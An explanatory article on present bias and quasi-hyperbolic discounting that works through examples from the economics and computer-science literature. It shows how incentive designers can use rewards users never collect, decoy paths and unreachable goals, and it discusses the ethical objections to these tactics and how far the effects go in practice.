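# How rewards for engagement can exploit present bias, and why users quit or stay

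## Present bias and why people quit what they start

Present bias is the tendency to give immediate benefits and drawbacks extra weight relative to all later ones. A person with the bias may decide on Sunday to start exercising on Monday, then on Monday prefer to start on Tuesday. Economists use the idea to explain why people put off unpleasant jobs, abandon projects halfway and pay for gym memberships they hardly use. The designer of an app or a rebate decides what customers must do to earn a reward, how large it is and when it arrives. A designer who knows that customers overweight the present can set those terms to help them finish, or to profit when they don't. Many online services have a direct stake in this because they earn money from engagement, meaning measured use such as session length, visits or messages sent.

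### Discounting with two numbers

The traditional economic model assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate. Each further period of delay multiplies a payoff's value by the same factor, δ (delta), usually a little below 1. A person who discounts this way can be very impatient and still never change her mind merely because time has passed. For that reason, as Cheung (2024) points out in *Time Preference*, differences in ordinary patience predict who makes short-sighted choices in general, but not temptation or trouble with self-control.

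The β–δ model, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, adds one number, β (beta), to the traditional model. A payoff now counts in full, while a payoff t periods away counts as βδ^t times its value, where β lies between 0 and 1. A smaller β reduces the weight of every future payoff, which means a stronger present bias. When β = 1, the model is the same as the traditional one.

Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, gives an example with β and δ both at 0.95 and periods of one week. A person chooses between $100 next week and $110 in two weeks. Today, the $100 is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 100 = 90.25 to her and the $110 is worth 0.95 × 0.95² × 110 = 94.31, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. A week later, the $100 is available immediately and is worth the full 100, while the $110 is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 110 = 99.28, so she takes the $100. Economists call this time inconsistency: she changes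 her plan when the time comes to act on it, though no cost, reward or information has changed. With β = 1, she would have chosen to wait both times. Her choice reverses because β reduces both sums by the same proportion when both are in the future, but reduces only the $110 once the $100 is immediate.

Real people report preferences like this. The psychologist George Ainslie wrote in 1991 that most adults would rather have $50 immediately than $100 in two years, yet almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) quotes that finding and reproduces it with a different model, in which discounting varies at random. A reversal alone therefore does not prove that the β–δ model is the right description.

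*Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) sketches the history of the idea. Robert Strotz analysed time-inconsistent preferences in general in 1956. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used the β–δ formula in 1968, around the time psychologists were fitting similar curves to the behaviour of animals. The subject took hold in economics only after David Laibson's 1994 dissertation.

In a 1991 article, George Akerlof described having a parcel to send and planning every day to send it the next day. This went on for months, until a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) models the story as present bias. Suppose sending the parcel has a cost of 10, each day of delay adds a cost of 1, β is 0.8 and δ is 1. Sending it today feels like a cost of 10, while sending it tomorrow feels like 0.8 × (10 + 1) = 8.8, so tomorrow looks better.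 The comparison is the same every morning, so after thirty days the delay has added a cost of 30 and the parcel still has to be sent.

Akerlof's story depends on a mistaken belief as well as a bias, because each day he expected to act the next day. Economists call present-biased users naive if they expect to be free of the bias in future, and sophisticated if they correctly foresee it. Strotz drew this distinction, and O'Donoghue and Rabin based much of their work from 1999 onwards on it, including work on people who only partly foresee their bias.

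Collins uses a library fine to show how naive and sophisticated borrowers reason. They can pay one of three amounts: $10 today, $15 next week or $25 in two weeks. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, these feel today like $10, $7.50 and $12.50, so the naive borrower puts off paying for a week. By then the $15 is immediate and the $25 feels like $12.50, so he waits again and pays $25. Working backwards, the sophisticated borrower sees that if she waits once she will wait twice, so she compares $10 with $12.50 and pays today.

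### Quitting after the first step

Procrastinators like Akerlof do eventually finish, though the delay leaves them worse off. In abandonment, a person spends effort and then quits before collecting the reward. Kleinberg and Oren's smallest example has two steps. The first takes 1 unit of effort, the second takes 4, and finishing both brings a reward worth 7. The person is naive, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

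At the start, the first step is immediate and counts in full, while the second step and the reward are in the future and count half. The perceived effort is 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 and the perceived reward is ½ × 7 = 3.5, so the task looks worthwhile and the person begins.

At the second step, the effort of 4 is immediate. The reward still counts as 3.5, because in this model it always comes at least slightly later than the effort that earns it. Since 4 is more than 3.5, the person quits, having put in an effort of 1 and received nothing.

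A person without present bias compares a total cost of 5 with a reward of 7 at the start, then a remaining cost of 4 with the same reward at the second step. She finishes with a gain of 2. A sophisticated person with β = 1/2 never starts, because she foresees that she would quit at the second step, after a cost of 1 and no reward. She loses nothing but misses the gain of 2.

The naive person starts and then quits across a range of rewards and values of β. With the costs and β unchanged, she does the first step and gives up at the second if the reward is between 6 and 8. Below 6 she never starts, and above 8 she finishes and collects the reward. With the reward kept at 7, people with β below 1/3 never start, those above 4/7 (about 0.57) finish, and those in between lose out by starting and then quitting. The most strongly biased people avoid this loss because even the first step puts them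 off.

The order of the steps matters too. A naive person will start a two-step task and then drop it only if the first step takes less than (1 − β) times the effort of the second, or less than half when β = 1/2. If the example is reversed so that the step requiring 4 units of effort comes first, the perceived effort at the outset is 4.5 and the perceived reward is 3.5, so nobody with this β starts. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) reaches the same conclusion in a model where people also choose when to do each stage: naive people start and fail to finish when the later stages take more effort.

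The sophisticated person can also commit herself in advance. At the outset she wants to finish, since 3 is less than 3.5, but she doesn't start because she expects to quit. Suppose she promises to pay a friend 1 immediately if she quits. At the second step, quitting would then mean losing 1, while continuing feels like losing 0.5, so she continues. It is less clear how well such commitments work outside the model. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch's study of deadlines as a cure for procrastination was for years the standard evidence, but *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) reports that the results of that study's second experiment did not replicate.

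### How strong the bias is

To measure β, experimenters usually give people a list of choices between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one, raising the later sum line by line until the person agrees to wait. They then delay both payments by the same amount, such as a month, and offer the choices again. If people are more patient when the sooner payment is a month away than when it is immediate, the estimate of β is below 1. Cheung describes a more direct test, in which the experimenter comes back after the month and asks the original question again. This test is more convincing but harder to run, and some participants fail to return.

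Both methods have known weaknesses. People may prefer money now because it is more certain and easier to collect than money promised later, and that preference looks just like present bias. Money is also awkward to test with because, as O'Donoghue and Rabin stress, present bias concerns the timing of pleasure and effort, and someone with savings can buy dinner tonight regardless of when the experimenter pays them. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, therefore had people schedule real work as well as payments. They found very little time inconsistency over money and considerably more over effort.

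The newest pooled estimates fit that pattern. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and, after correcting for selective reporting, estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The estimate for effort fell between those for money and for rewards that people consume directly.

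These averages show a weaker bias than the literature once suggested. In *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, an earlier version of the same project, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) reported a corrected figure of 0.87 for money and noted that published estimates seemed to be drifting towards 1 over the years. The individual studies agreed little: 57% of the estimates for money indicated present bias, 36% indicated none, and 7% indicated the opposite bias. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) pooled 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates. They also found present bias on average and large differences between studies.

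Modellers tend to use wider ranges. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2025) cites field estimates of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for β and 0.90 to 0.99 for δ, based partly on the 2021 meta-analysis. The bottom of the β range now looks low for an average person, though it may well describe some people.

The δ range depends on the unit of time. O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that a person with no present bias who cares 1% less about tomorrow than about today would, through compounding, give next year an unrealistically low 2.6% of today's weight. Values of 0.90 to 0.99 are therefore plausible per year but hardly per day. Even the annual values may be too high. In *Individual Discount Rates*, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova estimate a mean annual discount rate of 0.33 after correcting for publication bias. At that rate, a year's delay removes about a quarter of a payoff's value, although a single discount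 rate may also capture some present bias.

Kleinberg and Oren set δ to 1, which does little harm for a task lasting a few days but can be misleading for longer ones. Akagi and Kurashima found that a lower δ makes people more likely to quit midway if β is small enough, but never causes them to do so without present bias (β = 1).

Part of the dispute is about whether the standard methods measure present bias correctly. In *Quasi-exponential discounting*, Cheung, MacGibbon and colleagues (2024) applied the usual method to people whose choices showed no present bias, since they did not shift when both dates moved together. The method still gave a β of 0.833, which was highly statistically significant. Reddinger (2025) gives a reason to suspect that many experiments instead underestimate present bias, because they carry out only one choice picked at random. When workers divided thirty to fifty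 minutes of tasks between two weeks, the measured bias was far greater if a decision was certain to take effect. Naivety is even harder to measure because it requires data on how people expected themselves to behave.

Taken at face value, the averages imply that the two-step trap works only under narrow conditions. With β at 0.75, a naive person will start and then quit only if the first step takes less than a quarter of the effort of the second. With β at 0.938, the first step must take less than about a sixteenth of the effort. The average person would finish Kleinberg and Oren's task and collect the reward of 7. A designer who wanted people to drop out would need a very easy first step, or customers with a stronger present bias than most.

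### What a designer can gain

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) distinguish activities whose drawbacks come first from activities whose rewards come first. Naive people do the first kind too late and the second kind too soon, and a designer can benefit from either mistake.

When the cost comes before the reward, the designer gains effort or money from people who quit before collecting. If the designer in the two-step example can use the first step on its own, she can get it free by offering a reward of 7, whereas a reward of 9 would get her both steps but she would have to pay it. An exploitative reward is one that changes what people do but that they never collect. It works only on people who are at least partly naive, since a sophisticated person would not start. The same tools can also help the customer. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026)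 uses Kleinberg and Oren's model to study how a teacher or a platform could rearrange a task so that a present-biased person finishes it.

A high drop-out rate is weak evidence of either intention, because people also quit the gym when they break a leg or find that they dislike treadmills. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that economists already blame present bias for behaviour that has more to do with habit or mistaken guesses about future tastes.

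When the reward comes first, a product gains time from people who stay longer than they planned. Suppose another ten minutes of video is worth 3 to a viewer now, and the sleep she loses will be worth 4 to her tomorrow. With β = 1/2, the lost sleep feels like only 2, so she keeps watching. That morning, when both were still in the future, she would have weighed 1.5 against 2 and planned to stop. Ten minutes later she faces the same comparison, much as Akerlof did with his parcel. After an hour she has had pleasure worth 18 and lost sleep worth 24, which is a net loss by the standard of her long-run self, meaning her preferences when nothing is immediate.

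Self-knowledge protects her less in this second case. The sophisticated viewer also feels 3 against 2 when she chooses, and foresight can make her give in earlier. In an example from Collins, two moviegoers with β = 1/2 can see a film worth 6 today, one worth 10 next week or one worth 16 the week after. The naive one plans to wait for the best film, but gives in after a week and sees the one worth 10. The sophisticated one knows she would do the same, and because 10 next week feels like only 5 now, she sees the film worth 6 today.

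## A car wash done for nothing

The idea of exploitative rewards came into the study of present bias from computer science. Kleinberg and Oren wanted to prove results about all multi-step tasks at once, so they needed a common way to write tasks down. The two-step task in which a naive person does the easy part and quits is one of the smallest cases. In larger tasks, a designer can also choose where to put rewards, and some of the cheapest options include rewards at points that nobody reaches.

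### Tasks as maps

Their format is the task graph, a set of points connected by arrows. Each point is a state of progress, such as "car washed, room still dirty". Each arrow is a step from one state to another and takes an amount of effort, which can be zero. The arrows never lead back to an earlier state. One point is the start, another is the goal, and any route from start to goal is a way of completing the task.

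At each point the person looks over all the routes that lead to the goal. She counts the very next step in full and everything after it, reward included, at β times its true size. If the best route looks worth it, she takes one step along it. Then she does the whole calculation again from where she now stands, and may change course or quit. (As in the earlier examples, δ is 1.)

Setting a deadline in this model means removing an arrow. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) gives the example of Alice, whose family promises her €1 for washing the car. The car gets dirtier, so washing it on day i takes effort equivalent to €i/50. Waiting takes no effort, and her β is 1/3. Every day, washing the car tomorrow seems like less effort than washing it today, so she waits. On day 50, even the effort of washing it tomorrow feels equivalent to €0.34, while the reward feels like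 €0.33, so she gives up. If the family rules out waiting beyond day 16, she washes the car that day, with effort equivalent to €0.32, and collects her euro.

Kleinberg and Oren ended their paper by asking where to place rewards, which can go at any point on the map. The designer wants the person to reach the goal while claiming as little reward as possible. Kleinberg and Oren noted that this aim invites "exploitive" solutions, in which the person is motivated by a reward at a point she will never reach. They suggested that a designer could rule these out by allowing rewards only at points the person actually passes through.

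### The family's second offer

This example comes from Albers and Kraft. On day 50 the car is still dirty, and washing it would take Alice 1 unit of effort. Cleaning her room, which she has neglected for years, would take 6. Nobody in her family cares about the room, but they offer her €10 if she washes the car and then cleans the room.

Alice is naive and her β is still 1/3. Before she starts, the wash is immediate, while the cleaning and the €10 are both in the future. The perceived cost of the plan is 1 + ⅓ × (6 − 10) = −⅓, which is a gain, so she washes the car. After the wash, the cleaning is immediate and counts as the full 6, while the €10 still counts for only a third. The perceived cost of going on is 6 − ⅓ × 10 = 2⅔, and that of stopping is 0, so she stops. The family has a clean car and pays nothing, and Alice is worse off by 1.

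If the family had paid only for the wash, it would have had to offer at least €3, because a future €3 feels to Alice like 1, which is what the wash costs her.

A child without present bias would weigh a total cost of 7 against a reward of 10, do both jobs and gain 3. The family would then have paid €10 for a car wash that she would have done for €1. A sophisticated child with Alice's β would refuse the offer at once, because she would foresee that she would never clean the room and would therefore be washing the car for nothing.

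The trick works on Alice only if the promised reward is at least €9 and less than €18. Below €9 she doesn't start, and at €18 she cleans the room and collects. With β at 0.75, the pooled estimate for rewards other than money, the range shrinks to between €7.33 and €8, and a naive child offered €10 would finish both jobs and get the money. With β at 0.938, the estimate for money, no promise works. A family that doesn't know the child's β is therefore gambling. If every child would accept either offer, more than seven in ten must quit after the first job for a promise of €10 for both jobs to cost less on average than paying €3 for the wash alone.

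The loss can be larger than one car wash. One of Albers and Kraft's proofs uses a kind of ladder, shown here with simpler numbers. Suppose β is 1/2, each rung costs 0.4 to climb, and each has a side exit that costs 1 to take and gives a reward of 1.9. From the ground, climbing one rung and leaving by its exit has a perceived cost of 0.4 + ½ × (1 − 1.9) = −0.05, so the climber goes up. At the rung, the exit costs 1 and the reward feels like 0.95, so she doesn't take it. But climbing to the next rung and leaving there again has a perceived cost of −0.05, so she keeps climbing. After ten rungs she has incurred a cost of 4 and received nothing. A climber without the bias would have left at the first exit with a gain of 0.5.

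I wouldn't expect many people to climb all ten rungs, and the model doesn't imply that real people would, because a naive person in a task graph never learns from the rungs below.

 

### Routes that are never taken

A path can be bait, just as a reward can. Kleinberg and Oren found a task that a person completes only because it includes a path she will not follow. In their slides for a talk on the paper, the reward at the goal is 12 and β is 1/2, so the reward always feels like 6. The first step takes 2 units of effort and leads to a fork. The upper path has steps that take 6 and then 2, and the lower path has steps that take 3 and then 6.

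At the start, the upper plan feels like 2 + ½ × 8 = 6, which is just acceptable, and the lower plan feels like 2 + ½ × 9 = 6.5, which is too much. She therefore sets out for the upper path. At the fork, the upper path's first step is immediate, so the path feels like 6 + ½ × 2 = 7 and she rejects it. The lower path now feels like 3 + ½ × 6 = 6, so she takes it. Its last step feels like 6, which is just acceptable, and she collects the reward of 12. She would never start if the designer removed the upper path, and she would quit at the fork if the designer removed the lower one.

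Kleinberg and Oren accept that such a layout could be a deliberate deception, but they also offer a kinder reading. Someone takes up the violin believing she will work hard enough to become a concert player. She later finds the work too much, carries on as an amateur and is glad that she learned. Nobody in particular deceived her, and she benefited from her mistake. She puts in 11 units of effort for a reward of 12, whereas without the mistake she would never have started and would have gained nothing.

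With different costs, the same layout can leave her with a loss. Suppose the first step costs 2.5, the upper path is a single step of 7, and the lower path has three steps of 1.5, 3 and 6. She again starts out for the upper path, switches to the lower one at the fork and reaches the goal, but now her total cost is 13 and the reward is only 12. A naive person never sets out on a plan whose true cost exceeds its reward, so such a loss can arise only when she changes plans on the way. Getting someone to the goal therefore doesn't prove that she was helped. *Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion* makes a related criticism of this line of research.

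According to that 2020 paper, researchers had previously studied whether a designer could get a biased person to finish, but not how to protect her from the bias itself.

A penalty can also change behavior without ever being charged. In *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Albers and Kraft (2017) let the designer choose a route and put a fee on every exit, each just large enough to make leaving look worse than staying, so the person stays and never pays. Albers and Kraft note that designers who use such tools may be "benevolent or self-serving", and the same mathematics applies to both.

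### How hard the trick is to plan

The family could work out its offer with simple arithmetic, but planning rewards for larger tasks is computationally hard. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014), in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, took up Kleinberg and Oren's question within months and studied three versions of it. In one, the designer may offer rewards that nobody claims, but they still count against the budget. In another, the person must collect every reward offered. The third also allows negative rewards, which are charges. In all three versions, Alice's family would do better to pay €3 for the wash than to promise €10, because the promise would count as €10.

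All three problems are NP-hard whenever β is below 1. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the tasks grow, and that a method that did would also solve many other problems that have no known fast solution. Tang and colleagues left open the fourth version, the only one in which the designer pays just for the rewards the person claims. Albers and Kraft settled it in 2016.

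They proved that deciding whether a given budget is enough is NP-complete for every β strictly between 0 and 1. This means it is as hard as the problems just described, although a computer can quickly check any particular scheme. The result holds even if the budget is zero, when the question is whether the designer can get the work for nothing. So unless all NP-complete problems have quick solutions, no quick method can always come within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible payout. Any multiple of zero is zero, so such a method would have to identify every task that a designer can get done free, which means solving the zero-budget problem. The problem is easier to approximate when unclaimed rewards do count. Fomin and Strømme (2019), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning: Simple Motivation Is Hard to Find*, credit Tang and colleagues with a method for that case that comes within a factor of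 two.

This hardness result offers users little protection, because it concerns the worst cases, which can be large and contrived. Fomin and Strømme studied a related problem, in which the designer removes options instead of placing rewards. It is NP-complete even if the task that remains contains a single fork, but their proof relies on enormous differences in the effort that steps require. If there are only a few forks and the effort for each step is a modest whole number, a computer can solve the problem in reasonable time. A designer also doesn't need the cheapest possible scheme, only a profitable one. She can draw up a few candidates and, if she has a fair idea of her customers' β, test each one quickly.

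Designers who rule out exploitative rewards face the same difficulty, because Tang and colleagues' problem is just as hard when the person must collect every reward. Anyone who knows a scheme's terms, such as a regulator, could also use the quick check to find out whether a naive person with a given β would end up unrewarded.

### People who know their bias

The people exploited so far have all been naive. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) models sophisticated people on the same task graphs. As in the two-step task, they never start what they won't finish. Decoy paths don't work on them either, because a sophisticated person who reaches the goal would also reach it for the same reward if every route except the one she took were removed.

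When a sophisticated person has to finish a task, foresight also limits how much her bias can raise the total cost. Suppose someone with β = 1/2 must send a parcel within ten days, and sending it costs 1 today but 90% more with each day of delay. A naive person always prefers to wait until tomorrow, because tomorrow's cost feels like 0.95 times today's, so she sends it on the last day at a cost of about 613. A sophisticated person foresees this and sends the parcel today for 1. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, however large the task, a sophisticated person's total cost is never more than 1/β times the lowest possible, which is twice the lowest in this example.

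When the task offers rewards instead of costs, the ranking of naive and sophisticated people flips. Suppose the same numbers are a prize that a person can take once, worth 1 today and 90% more each day for ten days. The naive person plans to wait for the full 613 but gives in on the ninth day and takes 323. The sophisticated person knows she would give in on the ninth day, so she would take the prize on the eighth, and the same reasoning carried back to today leads her to take 1 now. This is the moviegoers' problem from Collins, but far worse. A naive person always collects at least β times the best available total, while a sophisticated one may get a share that shrinks exponentially as the task grows. Prizes rarely grow by 90% a day, so the example shows how bad the result can get, not what is typical. A small change is enough to fix it here, since she waits and collects the full 613 if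 she can rule out taking the prize on the ninth day.

Foresight can also make a larger reward less effective. In another of their examples, β is 1/2 and the first step costs 3. After that step, the person can finish immediately at a cost of 3, or wait at no cost and finish later at a cost of 5. For a reward of 9, she does the task and finishes promptly because she knows she would quit if she waited. A reward of 10 is just enough to make her willing to finish late, so she foresees that she would delay. At the start, the whole task feels like it costs 3 + ½ × 5 = 5.5, while the reward feels like 5, so she refuses. For a reward of 11, she does the task but finishes late.

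Most people probably fall between the two types. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a review by the economist Stefano DellaVigna, who found several lines of evidence that people know about their bias but underestimate it. In the worst case, such people's losses can be as extreme as those of the fully naive. People who overestimate their bias are much safer, because their losses have a limit that depends on how strong they believe the bias to be.

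Alice can be exploited even if she is partly aware of her present bias. Suppose her β is 1/3 but she believes it will be 1/2 when the time comes to clean the room. She expects the €10 to feel like 5 by then, less than the 6 that cleaning costs, so she foresees quitting and turns the offer down. If the family promises €15 instead, she expects it to feel like 7.50 and washes the car. When it is time to clean the room, the €15 feels like 5, and she quits. Some promise will have this effect as long as she underestimates her bias at all, but the range of such promises narrows as her estimate becomes more accurate. If she believes her β to be 0.34, only promises between about €17.65 and €18 work, and at €18 the family has to pay.

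## A goal set too high to reach

Planning rewards on a task graph is hard partly because the task can branch in any way. Many everyday goals don't branch. If someone wants to exercise for 30 hours this month, or a salesperson needs a million dollars of sales this year to earn a bonus, all that matters is the total by the deadline. *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias* (Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima, 2024) shows that for goals like these, formulas can replace the search. A designer can calculate how far a naive user will get, when she will quit, and which goal will get the most work out of her, which is sometimes a goal she will never reach.

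All three researchers work at NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company. NTT (2024) described a benign use, a walking programme with a monthly step goal and incentives that depend on progress.

### How the user gets there, or doesn't

The user has T periods, say days, to raise her progress from 0 to a goal θ. She receives a reward R if she reaches the goal by the deadline and nothing otherwise. Making progress Δ in one period takes effort Δ^α, where α is greater than 1. With α = 2, doing twice as much in a day takes four times the effort, so the way to reach any goal with the least total effort is to do the same amount every day.

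At the start of each day, the user plans the rest of the task. As in Kleinberg and Oren's model, today's effort counts in full, later effort and the reward are multiplied by β, and δ is 1. Suppose α = 2 and the user still has a distance g to cover, with n days remaining after today. The plan that feels easiest is to cover a fraction β/(n + β) of the distance today and split the rest evenly over the remaining days. Without present bias, the fraction would be 1/(n + 1). On the first of 100 days, a user with β = 0.2 therefore does 0.2% of the work instead of 1%. She expects to make up the difference over the remaining days, but the next day she makes a new plan and again puts most of it off.

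For other values of α, the same reasoning holds with γ = β^(1/(α − 1)) in place of β inside the fraction. Repeating the step day after day gives her progress after t days:

x_t = θ × (1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t), where p_i = (T − i)/(T − i + γ).

Each p_i is the share of the remaining distance she leaves undone on day i. On the last day it is zero, so she finishes if she is still working then.

She may not still be working. With α = 2, the best plan available to her feels like an effort of βg²/(n + β), and the reward feels like βR. She goes on only while the first is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

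g² ≤ R × (n + β).

The general condition is g^α ≤ R × (n + γ)^(α − 1). Her quitting time, t*, is the number of days she works before this condition first fails. She never starts if t* = 0, abandons the goal partway if 0 < t* < T, and reaches it if t* = T. Once she quits, she doesn't resume, because the distance to the goal stays the same while the time runs out.

The condition also explains why quitting tends to come late. Early on, nearly all the effort lies in the future, so the user discounts it by the same factor β as the reward, and her bias hardly affects whether the task looks worthwhile. As the deadline approaches, a growing share of the remaining effort falls on today and counts in full, while the reward is still discounted by β. On the last day, all the effort is immediate, so she will cover a distance of at most √(βR), but postponing has left her with far more to do than an even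 pace would have. Her daily progress therefore rises until she quits, then drops to zero.

Akagi and colleagues illustrate this with ten periods, a goal of 1, a reward of 1 and α = 2. At β = 0.9, the user progresses almost evenly. At β = 0.3, she starts slowly and does 45% of the work in the last period. At β = 0.1, she gives up before the last period, after covering about 24% of the distance.

If a user's β is below a threshold, β0, some combination of goal and reward will make her start and then quit. Otherwise, she either finishes or never starts, whatever the goal and reward. At β0, the condition for the task to look worthwhile is equally strict on the first and last days. Below β0, it is stricter on the last day, so the task can look worthwhile to her on the first day but not later.

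Akagi and colleagues proved that β0 lies between (1 − 1/α)^(α − 1) and the square root of that number. As the number of periods grows, β0 approaches the lower bound very slowly. With α = 2, for example, the lower bound is 0.5, and β0 is still about 0.54 for 100 periods. The lower bound is always above 1/e, or about 0.368, so anyone with a β below 1/e can quit midway, whatever the shape of the effort curve.

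### A reward of 1 that draws more work when nobody collects it

Suppose a designer can offer a fixed reward and wants as much progress as possible in return. Akagi and colleagues give the example of a chief executive choosing the sales target an employee must reach to earn a bonus. The employee gives up if the target is too high, and relaxes after reaching it if it is too low.

If the designer wants the user to collect, the best goal is the highest one that passes her hardest test. For users with β at or above β0, that test comes on the first day, and with α = 2 the goal is √(R(T − 1 + β)). For users below β0 the test comes on the last day, and the goal is

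θ = √(βR) × (1 + β/1) × (1 + β/2) × … × (1 + β/(T − 1)).

If the designer is willing to use an exploitative reward, one that the user works for but never collects, she can drop the requirement that the user passes every test. For each possible quitting day, she works out the highest goal that would keep the user going through that day, and how much progress the user would have made by then. She then picks the day with the most progress. A 100-day task has only 100 candidates, so she can compare them in a spreadsheet.

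With 100 days, α = 2, β = 0.2 and a reward of 1, the best reachable goal is about 1.22. The user postpones 0.45 of that 1.22 until the last day, which takes 0.20 of her total effort of 0.22. She collects the reward, for a net gain of 0.78.

Now the designer announces a goal of 4.49 for the same reward. On the first day, this looks easily worthwhile to the user. After 93 days she has made 1.88 of progress and has 2.61 to go. Spread evenly over the remaining seven days, finishing would take an effort of 0.97, which her long-run self would still consider barely worthwhile. But today's portion counts in full, so finishing feels like 0.22 while the reward feels like 0.20, and she quits. The designer gets 54% more progress than the reachable goal would have brought, and doesn't have to give her the reward.

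The user's effort here is only about 0.06, because she spread it thinly over 93 days and never faced the rush at the end. She is 0.84 worse off than with the reachable goal, entirely because she missed the reward, since she worked less. Compared with no offer, she is worse off only by the 0.06 of effort. A person without present bias would have reached the same goal of 4.49 with an effort of 0.20 and collected the reward, so the goal is out of reach only for someone who postpones.

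Setting a goal too high to reach doesn't always increase the user's progress. If the goal is slightly above 1.22, she quits before the last day with progress of about 0.78, less than she would have made with the reachable goal. An unreachable goal has to be above roughly 1.93 to produce more progress than the reachable one. At 8.11 she quits halfway through with progress of 1.06, and above 9.96 she never starts.

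### Who falls for it

The same formulas give the following results for other values of β, again with 100 days, α = 2 and a reward of 1. Effort is the user's true effort, without discounting.

| β | Best reachable goal | Effort to reach it | Best unreachable goal | Progress before quitting | Effort before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.22 | 4.49 | 1.88 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 0.38 | 5.44 | 3.27 | 0.16 |
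| 0.4 | 4.49 | 0.67 | 6.55 | 5.26 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 7.97 | 1.27 | 9.20 | 8.39 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | 9.98 | 1.42 | none works | – | – |
| 0.75 | 9.99 | 1.10 | none works | – | – |

The designer's advantage from an unreachable goal shrinks from 54% at β = 0.2 to 35%, 17% and 5% in the next three rows. It disappears above β = 0.54, because a user who won't reach the goal doesn't start. The harm to the user grows as the designer's advantage shrinks. The effort she puts in before quitting, for which she gets nothing, rises from 0.06 at β = 0.2 to 1.02 at β = 0.5.

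A walking programme usually announces one goal to everybody. The goal of 4.49 traps a user with β = 0.2, but anyone with β of 0.4 or more will reach it and collect the reward. The designer therefore pays users with a weaker bias and gets free work from those with the strongest. Akagi and Kurashima list this inequality among three ethical objections to exploitative rewards. The other two are that repeated failure may wear down people's confidence in their abilities, and that users may stop trusting the designer and make less effort. Neither can happen in the model, because the user faces one task and never learns. Both matter a good deal to a company that sets a new goal every month, because a goal that exploits users in January may leave them discouraged by March.

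### The range estimated for people

The charts in the 2024 paper that show exploitative rewards working use β from 0.1 to 0.4. Pooled estimates of β in people are 0.75 or higher, and even the wider range of field estimates, 0.5 to 0.9, barely overlaps with the values in the table at which unreachable goals help. So with α = 2 and 100 days, setting an unreachable goal has no effect on a user with average present bias, but it remains a risk for the minority whose bias is much stronger.

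*Delta Matters*, the 2026 paper in which Akagi and Kurashima allow δ to be less than 1, adds a second condition, that δ be large. They mapped the ratio between the best progress with and without exploitative rewards over every combination of β and δ, and found it highest where β is small and δ is large. A small β makes the user postpone, so she keeps working towards something she won't finish, but a small δ makes a distant reward worth little to her from the start, so it lures her less. The ratio is lower when δ is small even though more people can then quit midway. With α = 2, quitting midway is possible at any β up to 1/(1 + δ), which is 0.5 when δ is 1 and about 0.67 when δ is 0.5.

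For a goal lasting a few months, a realistic daily δ is so close to 1 that it is unlikely to protect anyone from the trick, so whether the trick works depends on β.

The shape of the effort curve could change that conclusion. With α = 2, exercising for ten hours in one go takes ten times the effort of ten separate hours. With α = 1.1, it takes only about 26% more. Catching up at the end then seems to take little extra effort, so people postpone more and β0 rises above 0.78, which means a user with β = 0.75 can quit midway after all. But an unreachable goal still doesn't get the designer more progress. Over 100 days with a reward of 1, the best reachable goal for this user is 1.03, while the most progress she makes under any unreachable goal is 0.32. The researchers choose α for illustration and don't estimate it for any real task, so it is hard to say which case is closer to walking or studying.

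The last example also shows a gap in how these papers set up the problem. Their designer wants progress and treats the reward as already spent. A designer who keeps an uncollected reward might well prefer progress of 0.32 with no payment to progress of 1.03 with a payment of 1.

In the bottom rows of the table, the user reaches the goal at a loss, as can also happen with a decoy path. At β = 0.75, the best reachable goal takes 1.10 of effort for a reward of 1, leaving her 0.10 worse off than if she had never started. At β = 0.6, the loss is 0.42. In both cases the designer has picked the highest goal that still looks worthwhile on the first day, when the user expects to work at an almost even pace. She then postpones work, which adds unplanned effort. On each later day, she has already spent the earlier effort, so finishing looks worthwhile. Banning unreachable goals would not prevent this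 loss, but lowering the goal to 9 would turn it into a gain of about 0.11 for the user with β = 0.75.

### When time runs continuously

The results so far depend on dividing time into days and on a sharp drop in weight between today and tomorrow. *A Continuous-time Tractable Model for Present-biased Agents* (Akagi, Kim and Kurashima, 2025) removes both features. In this model, the user adjusts her pace at every instant and multiplies the value of a payoff s days away by 1/(1 + ks). This is hyperbolic discounting, the smooth curve that the β–δ model was meant to approximate. A larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 0.1 per day, a reward ten days away counts for half its value.

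With α = 2, a user who discounts hyperbolically can also start a task and then quit if the task lasts longer than (1 + √3)/k, or about 2.73/k. But Akagi and colleagues proved that she never makes more progress toward an unreachable goal than toward the best reachable one. Their theorem for hyperbolic discounting covers only α = 2. They proved the same result for exponential discounting with any α, where it is less surprising because a user who discounts exponentially never quits a task she has started.

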